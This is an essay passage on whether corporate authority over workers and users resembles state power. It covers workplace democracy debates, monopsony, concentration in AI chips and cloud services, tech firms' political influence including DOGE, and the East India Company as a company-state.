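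Founders tend to run younger companies in faster-moving industries, whose shares are volatile whoever is in charge. The study adjusted for company age, size and industry. It also used founders' deaths, which rule them out as chief executive, to separate the effect of having a founder in charge from other causes of volatility, and the estimated effect became larger. But companies in the sample rarely switched between a founder and another chief executive, so the founder result comes from comparing different companies. All of them were in the Fortune 500 in 1998, so the sample leaves out companies that had failed before then.

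Jones and Olken tested whether a country's economic growth changes when its leader changes, while Adams and colleagues tested whether a company's performance varies more under a powerful chief executive. Both results fit the idea that concentrated authority makes the individual leader matter more, but neither explains how such leaders stay in office.

The same variability affects shareholders and citizens differently. An investor can own shares in twenty founder-led companies, so one founder's success can make up for another's failure. The citizens of a dictatorship live under one ruler at a time and can't spread their risk this way. Tuck School of Business' *The Case for Powerful CEOs* describes research by Gordon Phillips in which powerful chief executives added significant value in competitive, fast-changing markets, so some shareholders may also have good reason to accept the risk.

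## Is a company's authority over workers and users like a state's authority over citizens?

Few of the people a company has power over could ever help remove its leader. Most are employees, who take its orders, or users, who accept terms they had no part in writing. Philosophers have argued mainly about the employees, usually asking whether managers should face some of the limits that people place on governments.

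### Anderson's private governments

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made the best-known case for the comparison in two lectures in 2015, *When the Market Was “Left”* and *Private Government*. She asked her audience to imagine a government that owns all of a society's productive property and centrally plans its economy. Almost everyone must obey a superior. The government can read people's messages, search them, dictate how they dress and punish them for their politics or their choice of partner. It can't imprison or execute anyone, and its usual punishment is exile. People are free to emigrate, but most can only move to another government of the same kind.

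This "communist dictatorship" is the ordinary American workplace, with the chief executive as dictator and dismissal as exile. Its economy is communist because the firm owns the equipment, and because managers assign work rather than allocating it through an internal market.

Anderson calls a government private with respect to the people under it if it can give them orders and punish them for disobeying without owing them an explanation. A club is private to outsiders but public to its members, who can attend meetings and question the officers. A state can therefore be a private government, as an absolute monarchy is, while a firm that answers to its workers is not one. Most employers fall between these two cases, because laws, unions and custom restrain them to different degrees.

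Much of her case rests on American law. The default in the United States is employment at will, which lets an employer dismiss a worker for any reason or none, with exceptions such as racial discrimination and union activity. Employers can therefore punish conduct outside work. In the early twentieth century, Ford's inspectors visited employees' homes unannounced, and only those who kept clean houses, ate well and didn't drink could earn the company's $5 a day. More recently, Penn State University threatened to charge employees $100 a month if they refused to answer a health survey that asked about their marriages and pregnancy plans. Such cases are good evidence of what the law allows, but not of how often employers use these powers.

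### Does a firm have any authority?

The economist Ronald Coase treated authority as the defining feature of a firm. In 1937 he argued that firms exist because hiring people who agree in advance to follow instructions is cheaper than repeatedly negotiating with independent contractors. A workman who changes departments doesn't do so in response to prices, he wrote, "but because he is ordered to do so". In principle, contractors could do all of a factory's work, each buying a half-finished product from one contractor and selling it to the next, but they would have to renegotiate whenever a machine broke down or demand changed. Anderson notes that some New England factories tried this system between the Civil War and the First World War. The contractors hoarded information, delayed innovations to gain leverage in the next negotiation, and wore out the machinery too quickly.

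Alchian and Demsetz thought an employer's authority over workers was an illusion. They likened employers to a grocer's customers and said that employees "order" their employers to pay them in the same sense that employers order them to work. González-Ricoy replies in *Little Republics* (2021) that the two sides' powers are unequal, because an employer can remove a worker from the firm by firing them, but a worker can't remove the employer by quitting. The stakes also differ, since a grocer who loses one of a thousand equal customers loses 0.1% of sales, but a worker who loses a job usually loses their whole wage.

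Some economists accept Coase's view and still oppose limits on managers, because limits would bring back the costs that firms exist to avoid. Anderson grants that managers need open-ended authority over work, but replies that efficiency can't explain why they should control what workers do at home.

Alchian and Demsetz would be right if workers lost nothing by leaving. An instruction that a worker can refuse without loss is only a proposal, so an employer's authority depends heavily on how much the worker would lose by leaving.

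### What it costs to leave a job

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks workers can usually leave a job easily enough for competition to protect them. In *Tanner lecture comment* (2015), his reply to Anderson, he argued that companies try to be pleasant and tolerant because this helps them recruit. Large companies pay more than small ones and tend to be more tolerant of their employees' personal tastes.

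He also argued that an employer with power over its workers won't necessarily use it to boss them around. Suppose changing jobs would cost an employee $3,000. The employer can make the job up to $3,000 worse before the employee leaves, either by cutting pay or by imposing rules the employee would pay up to $3,000 to avoid. If the rules don't benefit the company, cutting pay is more profitable, so the cost of leaving should lead to low wages more often than to petty tyranny. This argument is less reassuring when control is useful to the company, such as when it wants to keep out a union. It also assumes that managers pursue profit, but a supervisor who enjoys humiliating people may not lose any money by doing so.

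Cowen complains that Anderson ignores trade-offs. An employer who fires someone for racist posts may be protecting other employees, and bosses need discretion because contracts can't list every kind of misconduct. He says abuses of this discretion are relatively few and objects that Anderson never counts them, but he offers no count himself. He concedes that many jobs are too hard to leave, but blames this largely on government policies that tie health insurance, pensions and immigration status to particular employers.

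The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labour unions, published a review of the evidence by Chetan Cetty. Cetty, in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, disputes Cowen's account of monopsony, an employer's power to hold down wages. Cowen had cited a study that found Walmart had little such power outside parts of the rural South and centre of the United States. But monopsony doesn't require a town with one employer. As the economist Alan Manning has argued, finding an equally good job takes time and money, so a company can cut wages without losing all its staff. In the standard model,

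wage ÷ value the worker adds = ε/(1 + ε)

where ε is the percentage of its workforce that a company would eventually lose by cutting pay 1%. If it would lose 4%, workers receive 4/5, or 80%, of the value they add. Under perfect competition they would all leave, ε would be infinite, and they would receive the full value.

Contracts can make leaving a company even harder. A noncompete agreement bars a worker from joining or starting a competing business for some time. Cetty cites a survey of 11,505 people in which 18.1% were under a noncompete at the time, equivalent to about 28 million Americans. More than 30% of workers with noncompetes had heard about them only after accepting the job. Among workers paid less than the median, 21% had been bound by one at some time. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most noncompetes in 2024, but a court blocked the rule and the commission abandoned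 its appeal in 2025. California has long refused to enforce them, which makes it easier for AI researchers there to move between rival laboratories.

Gig work offers workers a limited way out of a company's authority. According to Cetty, only about 1% of American workers earned money through online labour platforms in 2016, and most of them were topping up other income. The share has probably changed since then.

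This is strong evidence that workers can't leave freely, but weaker evidence that they live under dictatorships. Most research on monopsony measures wages, and Cowen argues that employers use their advantage to hold down wages. Cetty's best answer comes from research on dangerous work. If workers were trading safety for money, those in the riskiest jobs should get the most extra pay. Instead, the workers with the least bargaining power face the greatest risks and get the least extra pay for them, so for these workers at least, poor conditions and low pay go together.

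### If democracy in the state, why not in the firm?

Robert Dahl, whose definition of power is the basis of many later measures, also wrote the standard argument for workplace democracy. In 1985 he argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing firms. Philosophers call this the parallel-case argument. González-Ricoy (2014), in *Firms, States, and Democracy*, sets out its steps:

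1. Firms resemble states in certain features.
2. Any one of these features is enough to justify democracy in the state.
3. Any one of them is therefore enough to justify democracy in firms.

The argument also fails if some feature of firms prevents its conclusion from following. Even if managers have the same kind of power as officials, fierce competition might make democracy unsuitable for a business.

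The argument helps test objections to worker control. An executive once responded to a proposal for it with, "What? And let the monkeys run the zoo!" But if people who lack expertise shouldn't govern complex institutions, most citizens shouldn't vote either. The French politician Boissy d'Anglas drew that conclusion in the 1790s, when he argued for government by the educated. Anyone who rejects his conclusion but still opposes worker control on these grounds has to explain why expertise matters more in a firm. Democracies also leave some decisions to specialists, so workers could elect a board without choosing the chief financial officer.

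In 2016 the political theorists Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras examined six objections to the comparison.

| Objection | The alleged difference |
|---|---|
| Ends | Firms pursue narrower aims than states |
| Property | Shareholders' property rights entitle them to control the firm |
| Consent | Workers agree to an employer's authority |
| Exit | Workers can leave more easily than citizens |
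| Expertise | Workers lack the knowledge to run a firm |
| Fragility | Firms collapse more easily than states |

They found all six inadequate. On property, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* points out that shareholders don't own a corporation the way a family owns its shop, since the corporation is a separate legal person. Owning something also doesn't give a person authority over other people. Someone who lends friends a car, for example, can't tell them what to do all day.

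Fragility is partly an empirical matter, and most of the evidence comes from codetermination, the German system that gives workers seats on company boards. Cowen cites a 2002 study that put its cost at 26% of shareholder value. González-Ricoy cites newer research that found no such harm and some signs of higher investment. The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The older study compared boards on which workers held half the seats with boards on which they held a third, while the leading newer one compared a third with none. Workers with a third of the seats can't outvote the other board members, so the finding that they do no harm is little evidence about a firm that workers control.

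Roberto Frega supports workplace democracy but thinks arguments of this form must fail. He considers them inconclusive and a distraction from the practical question of what democratising a workplace would involve. He also thinks they rest on a category mistake, because a state is a "second-order" association that sets a society's rules and goals, while a firm is a "first-order" association that pursues its own purposes within them.

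Cockburn and Preminger, in *Migration and demos in the democratic firm*, reply that this distinction assumes what it should prove if it is true by definition, and has exceptions if it is a claim of fact. They cite the chartered companies that once had armies, and plans for zones in Honduras with private security and separate courts. These exceptions don't do much to show that an ordinary employer is like a state, because it has neither an army nor its own courts. Frega's complaint that the argument is inconclusive is harder to answer, because a critic can meet any list of similarities with a list of differences. But the argument can still succeed if its defenders explain why states need democratic control and show that the same reason applies to firms.

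### Four differences between a boss and a government

González-Ricoy takes this approach in his later article, where he considers physical coercion, the costs of entry and exit, the breadth and depth of authority, and final authority.

The philosopher Jan Narveson points out that a state can send armed men after people who disobey it, while a manager can at worst dismiss them. González-Ricoy replies that threats can compel people without violence. Excommunication could be worse than a beating to a medieval Christian, and dismissal can bring poverty and depression. He adds that citizens are entitled to control even acts of government that force nobody to do anything, such as a public apology. That example is less convincing, because a government that apologises also taxes and imprisons people, which may be why citizens need control over it. Force also makes other abuses harder to resist. A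 dictator can jail the organisers of a protest, but workers who lose their jobs can still sue or talk to journalists. González-Ricoy's argument does establish that dismissal is serious enough to require a good reason and a fair procedure.

Richard Arneson, another philosopher, considers voluntariness the most important difference. People choose their employers and can leave them, while most citizens were born under their government. González-Ricoy compares two equally ruthless dictatorships, only one of which lets people emigrate. The freedom to leave makes that one somewhat less objectionable but hardly acceptable. Towns are much easier to leave than countries, yet nobody thinks this makes local elections pointless. Being free to leave may be enough to make a boxing match acceptable, but a match is soon over, while employment takes up most of the day for years.

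The example of the town is a good argument that easy exit doesn't remove the need for accountability. It is less helpful in deciding how much accountability a firm needs, because a town also governs children and people too poor or ill to move, whereas employees joined as adults. Exit also protects people with rare skills, such as OpenAI's staff in 2023, far better than it protects night-shift workers in a warehouse. In *The Republican Case for Workplace Democracy* (2014), González-Ricoy argues that letting everyone leave without loss is neither possible nor desirable. For example, a company may be unwilling to pay for long training if the trainee can leave the next day.

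A state's authority is also broader than an employer's, and can affect people's lives more deeply. González-Ricoy replies that employment contracts leave much unspecified. A manager can change a worker's hours without notice or appeal, record phone calls and track footsteps. Employers also choose the goals that people pursue all day, which liberal states are not supposed to do. But he accepts that a boss can ban crucifixes at work but not a religion. The law largely determines how broad an employer's authority is. Employers who must show good cause for dismissal have less power over their employees' private lives than those who can fire at will. This part of the comparison therefore supports narrowing managers' powers at least as strongly as it supports giving workers a vote on how managers use them.

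Finally, workers can appeal to a court above the company, but no higher body can overrule a sovereign state. The philosopher Christopher McMahon infers that democracy is necessary only at the top, so citizens could legitimately decide that workers should have little say at work. González-Ricoy answers that an all-powerful presidency for life would be undemocratic even if voters had chosen the president. He is right that a democratic parliament doesn't make every authority beneath it acceptable. Even so, workers' recourse to a higher authority seriously weakens the comparison with a dictator, whose subjects have no parliament that could shorten their working day or outlaw unfair dismissal. How much such laws help workers depends on enforcement. Anderson reports that American employers determined to keep out unions often fire anyone who mentions one, because few workers can afford to go to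 court.

González-Ricoy concludes that firms should meet standards comparable to those for legitimate states, including civil liberties, fair procedures and accountability to workers, unless there are weightier reasons against it. He doesn't think efficiency usually outweighs these standards. Sending children up chimneys might have saved householders money, but nobody now regards that as a reason to allow it.

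### Users, who are neither employees nor citizens

People who use a search engine or an AI model rarely take orders from the company that runs it. The company sets terms and can close their accounts, much as a shop can refuse a customer. It can't use force against them, and they can take it to court. Drivers and sellers who earn a living through a platform are more like employees, since the company may set their prices and can cut off their income. For other users, how closely the company's authority resembles a state's depends mainly on how hard the service is to leave and how much of their lives it affects.

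Econlib's *exit and voice 2* (2012) describes exit as powerful for customers, harder but still effective for workers, and unavailable to citizens. Experiments with internet users suggest that even an easy exit does little to restrain a company if most users never consider leaving. In a study published in 2025, the economist Hunt Allcott and four colleagues made Google users choose between search engines. This raised Bing's market share by only about one percentage point, so the effort of switching was not what had kept people with Google. But a third of those who were paid to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep using it, and when the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back.

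Someone who quits a social network loses touch with the people who stay. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would accept to give up their accounts for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while their peers stayed. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for the same on Instagram. Continued use is poor evidence of consent to a network's rules, since many students stayed on services they would have preferred nobody to use.

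AI models don't tie people to their friends in this way. Users can put the same question to a competitor's model, and the leading models have similar abilities. But users who switch may lose their stored conversations, the software they have built around one model, or a model whose manner they like. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Competitors couldn't offer GPT-4o because OpenAI had never released its weights. Users had some influence through complaints and cancelled subscriptions, but no right to a say in the decision. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can keep using it whatever its developer decides.

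Fair procedures would often help users more than a vote. When a company closes someone's account, that person needs to know why and have someone to appeal to. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain account suspensions and handle complaints about their decisions. It doesn't let users choose the rules, so a platform that complies could still be a private government in Anderson's sense.

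Organisations can find it harder to leave than individuals do. In 2025 Britain's competition regulator reported that fewer than 1% of customers switched cloud provider each year. Customer satisfaction could partly explain this, but the regulator also found technical and commercial barriers, including charges for moving data out. A ministry may need years to move its records and software, but it can negotiate its contract, and its government can change the laws that apply to the company.

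## When does market concentration become political power?

Laws affect how much power a company has over its workers and users, for instance by banning noncompete agreements or requiring platforms to explain why they closed an account. Companies therefore have good reason to try to influence the law. Market concentration doesn't prove that they succeed, though critics of the technology industry often treat it as proof. A few firms can dominate a market without having any influence over legislation, and an industry made up of small firms can have a lot of influence.

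### Chips, cloud services and computing capacity

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American competition authorities generally call a market moderately concentrated if the squares of firms' percentage shares add up to between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated if the total is higher. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger is likely to increase market power if it adds more than 100 points to this total. A merger between firms with shares of a% and b% adds (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab points, so two firms with 8% each would add 128.

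Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported estimates by Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26% of the world market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each, while another twelve companies had about 1% each. The score is therefore roughly

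26² + 19² + 16² + (2 × 4²) + 3² + (3 × 2²) + (12 × 1²) = 1,358

Smaller firms would add only a few points. The market for AI chips is far more concentrated.

| Market | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, by spending, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,360 |
| AI chips, by computing power shipped, fourth quarter of 2025 | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 21.6%, AMD 5.0% | About 4,800 |
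| AI chips, by value of sales, first quarter of 2026 | Nvidia 83% | At least 6,889 |
| AI computing capacity, by owner, fourth quarter of 2025 | Five companies with 71% between them | At least 1,008 |

The chip shipments come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, the sales by value from Stead and Hobbs, and the ownership figures from the research group Epoch AI. The five owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, had a combined share of 63% in early 2024. The score for ownership would be lowest if the five had equal shares.

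The score for chips depends on which chips count as part of the market. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google was the only direct customer for its own chips until it began selling them to companies such as Anthropic in 2026. Without Google's chips, Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped rises to almost 84% and the score to about 7,100. *Market Definition* (2024) measures this kind of sensitivity with the Shapley–Shubik index, a relative of Banzhaf's voting index, by treating each firm as a voter whose inclusion might push a market's score above 1,800. In its example, two firms were equally important even though one had twice the other's market share. The choice of which firms to include matters less for AI chips, because Nvidia's share alone puts the score above 1,800 under any of these definitions.

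Owning computing capacity is also different from using it. Epoch AI found that Google owned the most at the end of 2025, mainly because of the chips it designs itself. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Together with xAI, they probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million operating worldwide, by Epoch AI's best guess. Stead and Hobbs say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which Meta is also among the four largest owners. These shares could change quickly, since the capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

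None of these scores measures political power. The only cinema in a small town scores 10,000 in its local market but has no influence over national law. Estate agents work in a fragmented industry, yet the National Association of Realtors, with more than a million members, is regularly among the biggest spenders on lobbying in Washington.

The index also doesn't measure how much money firms have. Amazon's share of the cloud market fell from 29% to 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which by itself would lower the index. But the whole market grew by 55% over the same period, so Amazon's cloud sales rose 39% to $46 billion, which gave it more money to spend on politics.

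The index also doesn't measure ties between different markets. Google made no fitness trackers before it bought Fitbit, so the purchase left the score for fitness trackers unchanged. Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025), in *Google's hidden empire*, count more than 6,000 companies that Google has acquired, supported or invested in, and argue that competition authorities neglect this kind of power. Their total overstates Google's control, since supporting a start-up is not the same as running it, but they are right to object to judging a company one market at a time.

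### The Medici vicious circle

The economist Luigi Zingales argues in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that firms with market power have both more ability and more need to gain political power, whereas standard economic theory treats firms as unable to influence the rules they operate under. In his account, firms can use political power to make more money, which buys more political power. He calls this a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to dominate Florence in the fifteenth century. The Medici kept the city's republican offices, but their allies chose the names that went into the bags from which the city drew its officials.

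ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains why concentration gives firms a motive to lobby. In a highly competitive market, lobbying usually costs a firm more than its share of the benefit, and the firm has no unusual profits to pay for it. Suppose a proposed regulation would cost an industry $100 million and a campaign to defeat it would cost $5 million. If the industry has 100 equal firms, each would save only $1 million, so none will pay for the campaign alone. If it has four, each would save $25 million, and any of them would pay. A merger can therefore create a motive to lobby, because two firms that would each save $4 million won't fund the campaign separately, but as one company they would save $8 million. Small firms can also lobby by sharing the cost through a trade association, as the estate agents do.

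Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti tested the link using American data on mergers, lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They found that mergers were associated with more lobbying by individual companies and trade associations, and with companies setting up their own lobbying teams and political action committees. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker. These results fit Zingales's argument, but a company that expects a fight over regulation may decide both to merge and to hire lobbyists, in which case the merger didn't cause the lobbying. A company can also spend more on lobbying without getting the laws it wants.

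Political power can in turn increase profit. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti found that Italian firms employing local politicians were more likely to survive and grew faster in revenue and staff, but not in productivity. Market leaders were the most politically connected and the least innovative. This pattern is what one would expect if connections protected firms from better competitors, although employing local politicians in Italy is very different from influencing national AI policy.

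Zingales doesn't think the circle is inevitable. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2018), the extent of the circle depends on six factors outside the market, including the condition of the media, the independence of prosecutors and courts, and campaign finance law. Two countries with equally concentrated industries could therefore have very different politics. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that companies may spend unlimited sums on independent political campaigning, so a company can turn profit into influence more easily there than in a country with strict spending limits.

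### From the market to politics

Donations from a single industry can support opposing policies, as the AI industry's did in the campaign for the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours light regulation under a single national law, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

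Large donations can also fail. In April 2025 Elon Musk and groups linked to him spent more than $20 million on an election for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, and their candidate lost by about ten percentage points.

A company can also influence a government by deciding where to invest. Political economists usually call this structural power, and call lobbying and donations instrumental power, although Alina Utrata reverses the terms in her essay for *Oligarchic sovereignty*. Governments may make concessions before anyone threatens them. Atal and colleagues recount that in 2021 Nevada's governor, Steve Sisolak, proposed letting technology companies set up local governments with their own taxes, school districts and courts. Each company would have had to buy at least 78 square miles of land and invest $1 billion. The plan provoked an immediate backlash, and he soon dropped it.

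A company's threat to invest elsewhere is strongest before it has built anything. It loses leverage once it has built a mine or a factory that it can't move, which the economist Raymond Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain". The same should be true of data centres. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that a few very large customers can influence how a region plans its electricity supply while remaining free to choose another region. But he also cites Ohio, which introduced special electricity tariffs for data centres so that they would bear more of the risk of expanding the grid.

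Some companies can mobilise their users. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue that platforms gain influence from consumers who rely on them every day and don't want politicians to interfere. In 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the number of Uber cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed passengers the long waits it said the limit would cause, and the city shelved the plan. Culpepper and Thelen think this support is conditional, because people may turn against a platform once they think about an issue as citizens rather than consumers. New York did cap the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018. Users' attachment can also work against a company, as it did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and users objected.

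All of these methods work by changing what an official decides, but infrastructural power, which is control of a system that others depend on, does not. Utrata's example is Musk's control of the Starlink satellites that Ukraine uses. The sociologist Michael Mann used the same term to mean almost the opposite, a state's capacity to carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

Infrastructural power depends more on how hard a supplier is to replace than on its market share. A ministry that keeps all its records with Amazon effectively has one supplier, even though the world cloud market scores only about 1,360 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration. A market that looks competitive can also rely on a single company. If four AI models each had 25% of their market, the index would be 2,500, but if they all ran on the same company's cloud, the index for their hosting would be 10,000.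 Marciniak sees the greatest risk to people's rights where a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them.

In 2020 Amazon claimed to provide cloud services to more than 6,000 government agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. Utrata thinks technology companies might threaten to disable government systems to gain leverage. She gives no example of a cloud provider doing so, and a provider that did would alarm its other government customers. The possibility may still make officials more cautious, but that would be hard to observe.

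### Musk in government

A business leader can also gain political power by taking a government post. Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections. Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on the day he took office in January 2025 by renaming an existing White House technology unit. He publicly described Musk as its head, although the White House told a court that Musk was an adviser with no authority to make decisions himself.

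Over the next few months, DOGE's staff sought control of the computer systems of several agencies, including the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). According to Utrata, they went to agencies' headquarters and demanded access, and employees who refused had to go on leave. Others lost access to their email. She compares this with Musk's takeover of Twitter, when he also brought in a handful of loyal young programmers and shut out employees he distrusted.

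Court documents show that people working for DOGE had "read-and-write" access at the Treasury, whose systems pay out Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid money, and tax refunds. Treasury officials testified that one employee had mistakenly received permission to change a payment database, and that they had found no sign that he used it. A federal judge temporarily blocked DOGE's access to the payment systems in February 2025. In June, the Supreme Court allowed DOGE to see Social Security records while a separate case continued.

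Utrata calls this "computer capture". Congress had already approved the spending, and reversing that decision would have taken months of negotiation and a vote. Someone who controls the payment system can stop the money without persuading anybody. She suspects this was the administration's aim at the Treasury, though the documents don't establish that motive. The political scientist Henry Farrell made a similar argument at an event summarised by Harvard Kennedy School. He said DOGE had found weaknesses in the government's technical systems and could exploit them for purposes the systems' designers never intended.

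Utrata is right that control of the computers made it possible to bypass other officials. But Musk's companies didn't own those computers, and DOGE's staff got into the agencies because the president had told the agencies to cooperate. This looks more like a president using a trusted outsider to get around his own bureaucracy and the legislature, as in executive aggrandizement, than like a company capturing a state. If Musk had captured the state, he should have been able to keep his position against the president's wishes.

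Musk never had that kind of security. His post was temporary, limited to 130 days a year, and he left at the end of May 2025. Within days he attacked Trump's main budget bill, and Trump responded by threatening to cancel his companies' government contracts. Musk could not stop the bill, which became law in July. In November the director of the government's personnel office said DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body. Many of its effects outlasted it, including the closure of USAID.

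Market concentration explains little of Musk's route into government. Much of his fortune at the time was in Tesla shares, and Tesla sold about 2% of the world's new cars in 2024, which would add only 4 points to the car market's concentration index. The law professor Julie Cohen argued at the Harvard event that competition law is badly suited to this kind of power, because authorities bring cases against companies rather than their owners. A court could split a company in two and leave its founder just as rich. Cohen also argued that founders' voting control makes the problem worse, because selling shares to the public no longer makes founders more accountable.

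### Billionaires and democratic decline

Naudé (2025), in *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs*, argues that technology billionaires have contributed to the decline of democracy. He found that in the ten countries and territories with the most billionaires in 2024, the population-weighted average democracy score fell over the previous decade as the number of billionaires rose. Technology billionaires' share of all billionaires worldwide also grew, from 3% in 2001 to more than 13% in 2024.

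Naudé's strongest evidence is that democracy declined markedly in the United States and India but was stable in Germany and Canada, which also have many billionaires. German and Canadian fortunes come more from older industries, finance and retail. He suggests that digital technology gives its owners more power to control society, through surveillance and influence over what people read.

The comparison can't establish this, because two things that both change steadily over time will be correlated even if they are unrelated, and ten cases are too few to rule out other explanations. China and India have about three quarters of the group's population, so the weighted average mostly reflects those two. In Hong Kong, which Naudé classes as a democratic collapse, the decisive change was the security law that Beijing imposed in 2020. Vladimir Putin's government jailed or exiled several of Russia's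 most powerful billionaires as it became more autocratic. These cases suggest that rulers who dismantle democracy can subdue the rich rather than be subdued by them.

Naudé also repeats an estimate by Jeffrey Winters and Benjamin Page that the wealthiest Americans have thousands of times more political power than the average citizen. Their method infers power from wealth and income. In Dahl's terms, it measures the base of power rather than its amount, so it can't serve as independent evidence that wealth buys influence.

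### A circle with rivals in it

The Medici circle resembles authoritarian consolidation in that each success makes the next one easier. A ruler who has replaced the judges can pass laws that the old judges would have struck down, and a company that wins a favourable law can spend the profits on its next lobbying campaign. But the ruler already controls much of the state, while the company depends on officials who can refuse it, ask for more, or lose the next election.

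A company also has rivals it can't remove. An autocrat's ministers owe their jobs and budgets to the autocrat, and a minister who openly filed a complaint against the autocrat might end up in prison. Google doesn't depend on Microsoft for its revenue, so in 2024 it could complain openly to the European Commission about Microsoft's licensing terms for cloud customers.

How well rivals restrain one another depends on the law in question. Suppose a law would force the largest of three companies to share its data, which would cost it $10 million and benefit each of the others by $4 million. The two smaller companies have a reason to lobby for the law. If a safety law would instead cost each company $10 million, all three have a reason to oppose it together, however fiercely they compete for customers. Competition therefore protects better against one company's dominance than against the whole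 industry's influence.

Anthropic's donation is an exception because it supports stricter regulation that would also apply to Anthropic. Even a costly law could help large developers, though, because they may be able to afford compliance more easily than small ones. The donation at least shows that AI companies don't always take the same side.

Politicians can also gain the upper hand over companies. The AIER, an American free-market institute, criticises Zingales for overlooking that governments may come to control corporations in practice. Farrell sees signs of a related change in the United States and compares it to Russia, where a business needed a protector in the government or in organised crime. A company in that position may still make a lot of money and have a concentration score close to 10,000, but it has to keep its protector happy.

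## What happened when companies held the powers of a state?

Technology companies with allies in government still depend on officials to act for them. The English East India Company had its own officials, judges, tax collectors and soldiers, and it ruled much of India for about a century. In 1788 the philosopher and member of Parliament Edmund Burke called it "a state in the disguise of a merchant". Historians call such chartered companies company-states, and critics of the technology industry often cite them as precedents.

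### From a charter to an empire

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600. She gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia and let it make laws and punish offenders, provided its laws didn't conflict with England's. Later monarchs added to these powers. According to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022), the Company could raise its own forces and choose their commanders from 1661. In 1669 it gained control of Bombay, which Charles II had received as part of a dowry, and from 1677 it could mint money. Letters between London and India took about five months each way, so nobody in London could direct a war or negotiate a treaty in India.

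English law kept the East India Company's competitors out of trade with Asia. When the merchant Thomas Sandys planned a voyage there without a licence, the Company got the Admiralty to stop his ship on the Thames. His lawyers argued that the Company's powers made it "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The court sided with the Company in the 1680s, but its reason was that the king controlled foreign trade, just as he controlled war and peace.

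The Company also held rights from a second sovereign, the Mughal emperor, and used them against the English government. The directors told their staff in Asia to obtain Mughal grants in the Company's name rather than the English nation's, so that that government could claim no jurisdiction under them.

The Company became a major territorial power by gaining control of Bengal. In 1756 the nawab, Bengal's ruler, attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the city in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey that June. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. According to Srivastava, it now taxed 10 million people, twice England's population. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had 20 million subjects, an income of £5–6 million a year and an army of 50,000. Taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land to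 tax. The Company kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which probably killed millions of people.

### How Parliament took control

In 1767 Parliament began to ask whether Bengal belonged to the Company or the Crown. The Company put off a decision by agreeing to pay the government £400,000 a year, about 7–8% of the income Clive reported. Within three years it could no longer pay, because of corruption, the cost of its wars and the loss of its American tea trade to smugglers.

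The government offered a £1.5 million bailout, and Parliament attached conditions. The act of 1773 created a governor-general for Bengal and gave the government some oversight, but the Company kept its monopoly. Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further, setting up a board of six commissioners to supervise the Company's rule and forbidding schemes of conquest.

These decisions were hard to enforce. In June 1782 Parliament called for the removal of the governor-general, Warren Hastings, over his imprisonment of an Indian ruler. The Company agreed in August but reversed its decision in October because Hastings was winning a war. He left in 1785 at his own request. Burke then led the prosecution of Hastings in a trial before the House of Lords that began in 1788. Hastings had written that his authority over the territory of Benares didn't come from any act of Parliament. Burke answered that no government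 had ever delegated absolute power, but the Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants in 1813 and ended the Company's remaining trade in 1833, leaving it to administer territory. In 1857 much of its Bengal army, made up mostly of Indian soldiers, rebelled. The British government began ruling India directly the following year, and the Company ceased to exist in 1874.

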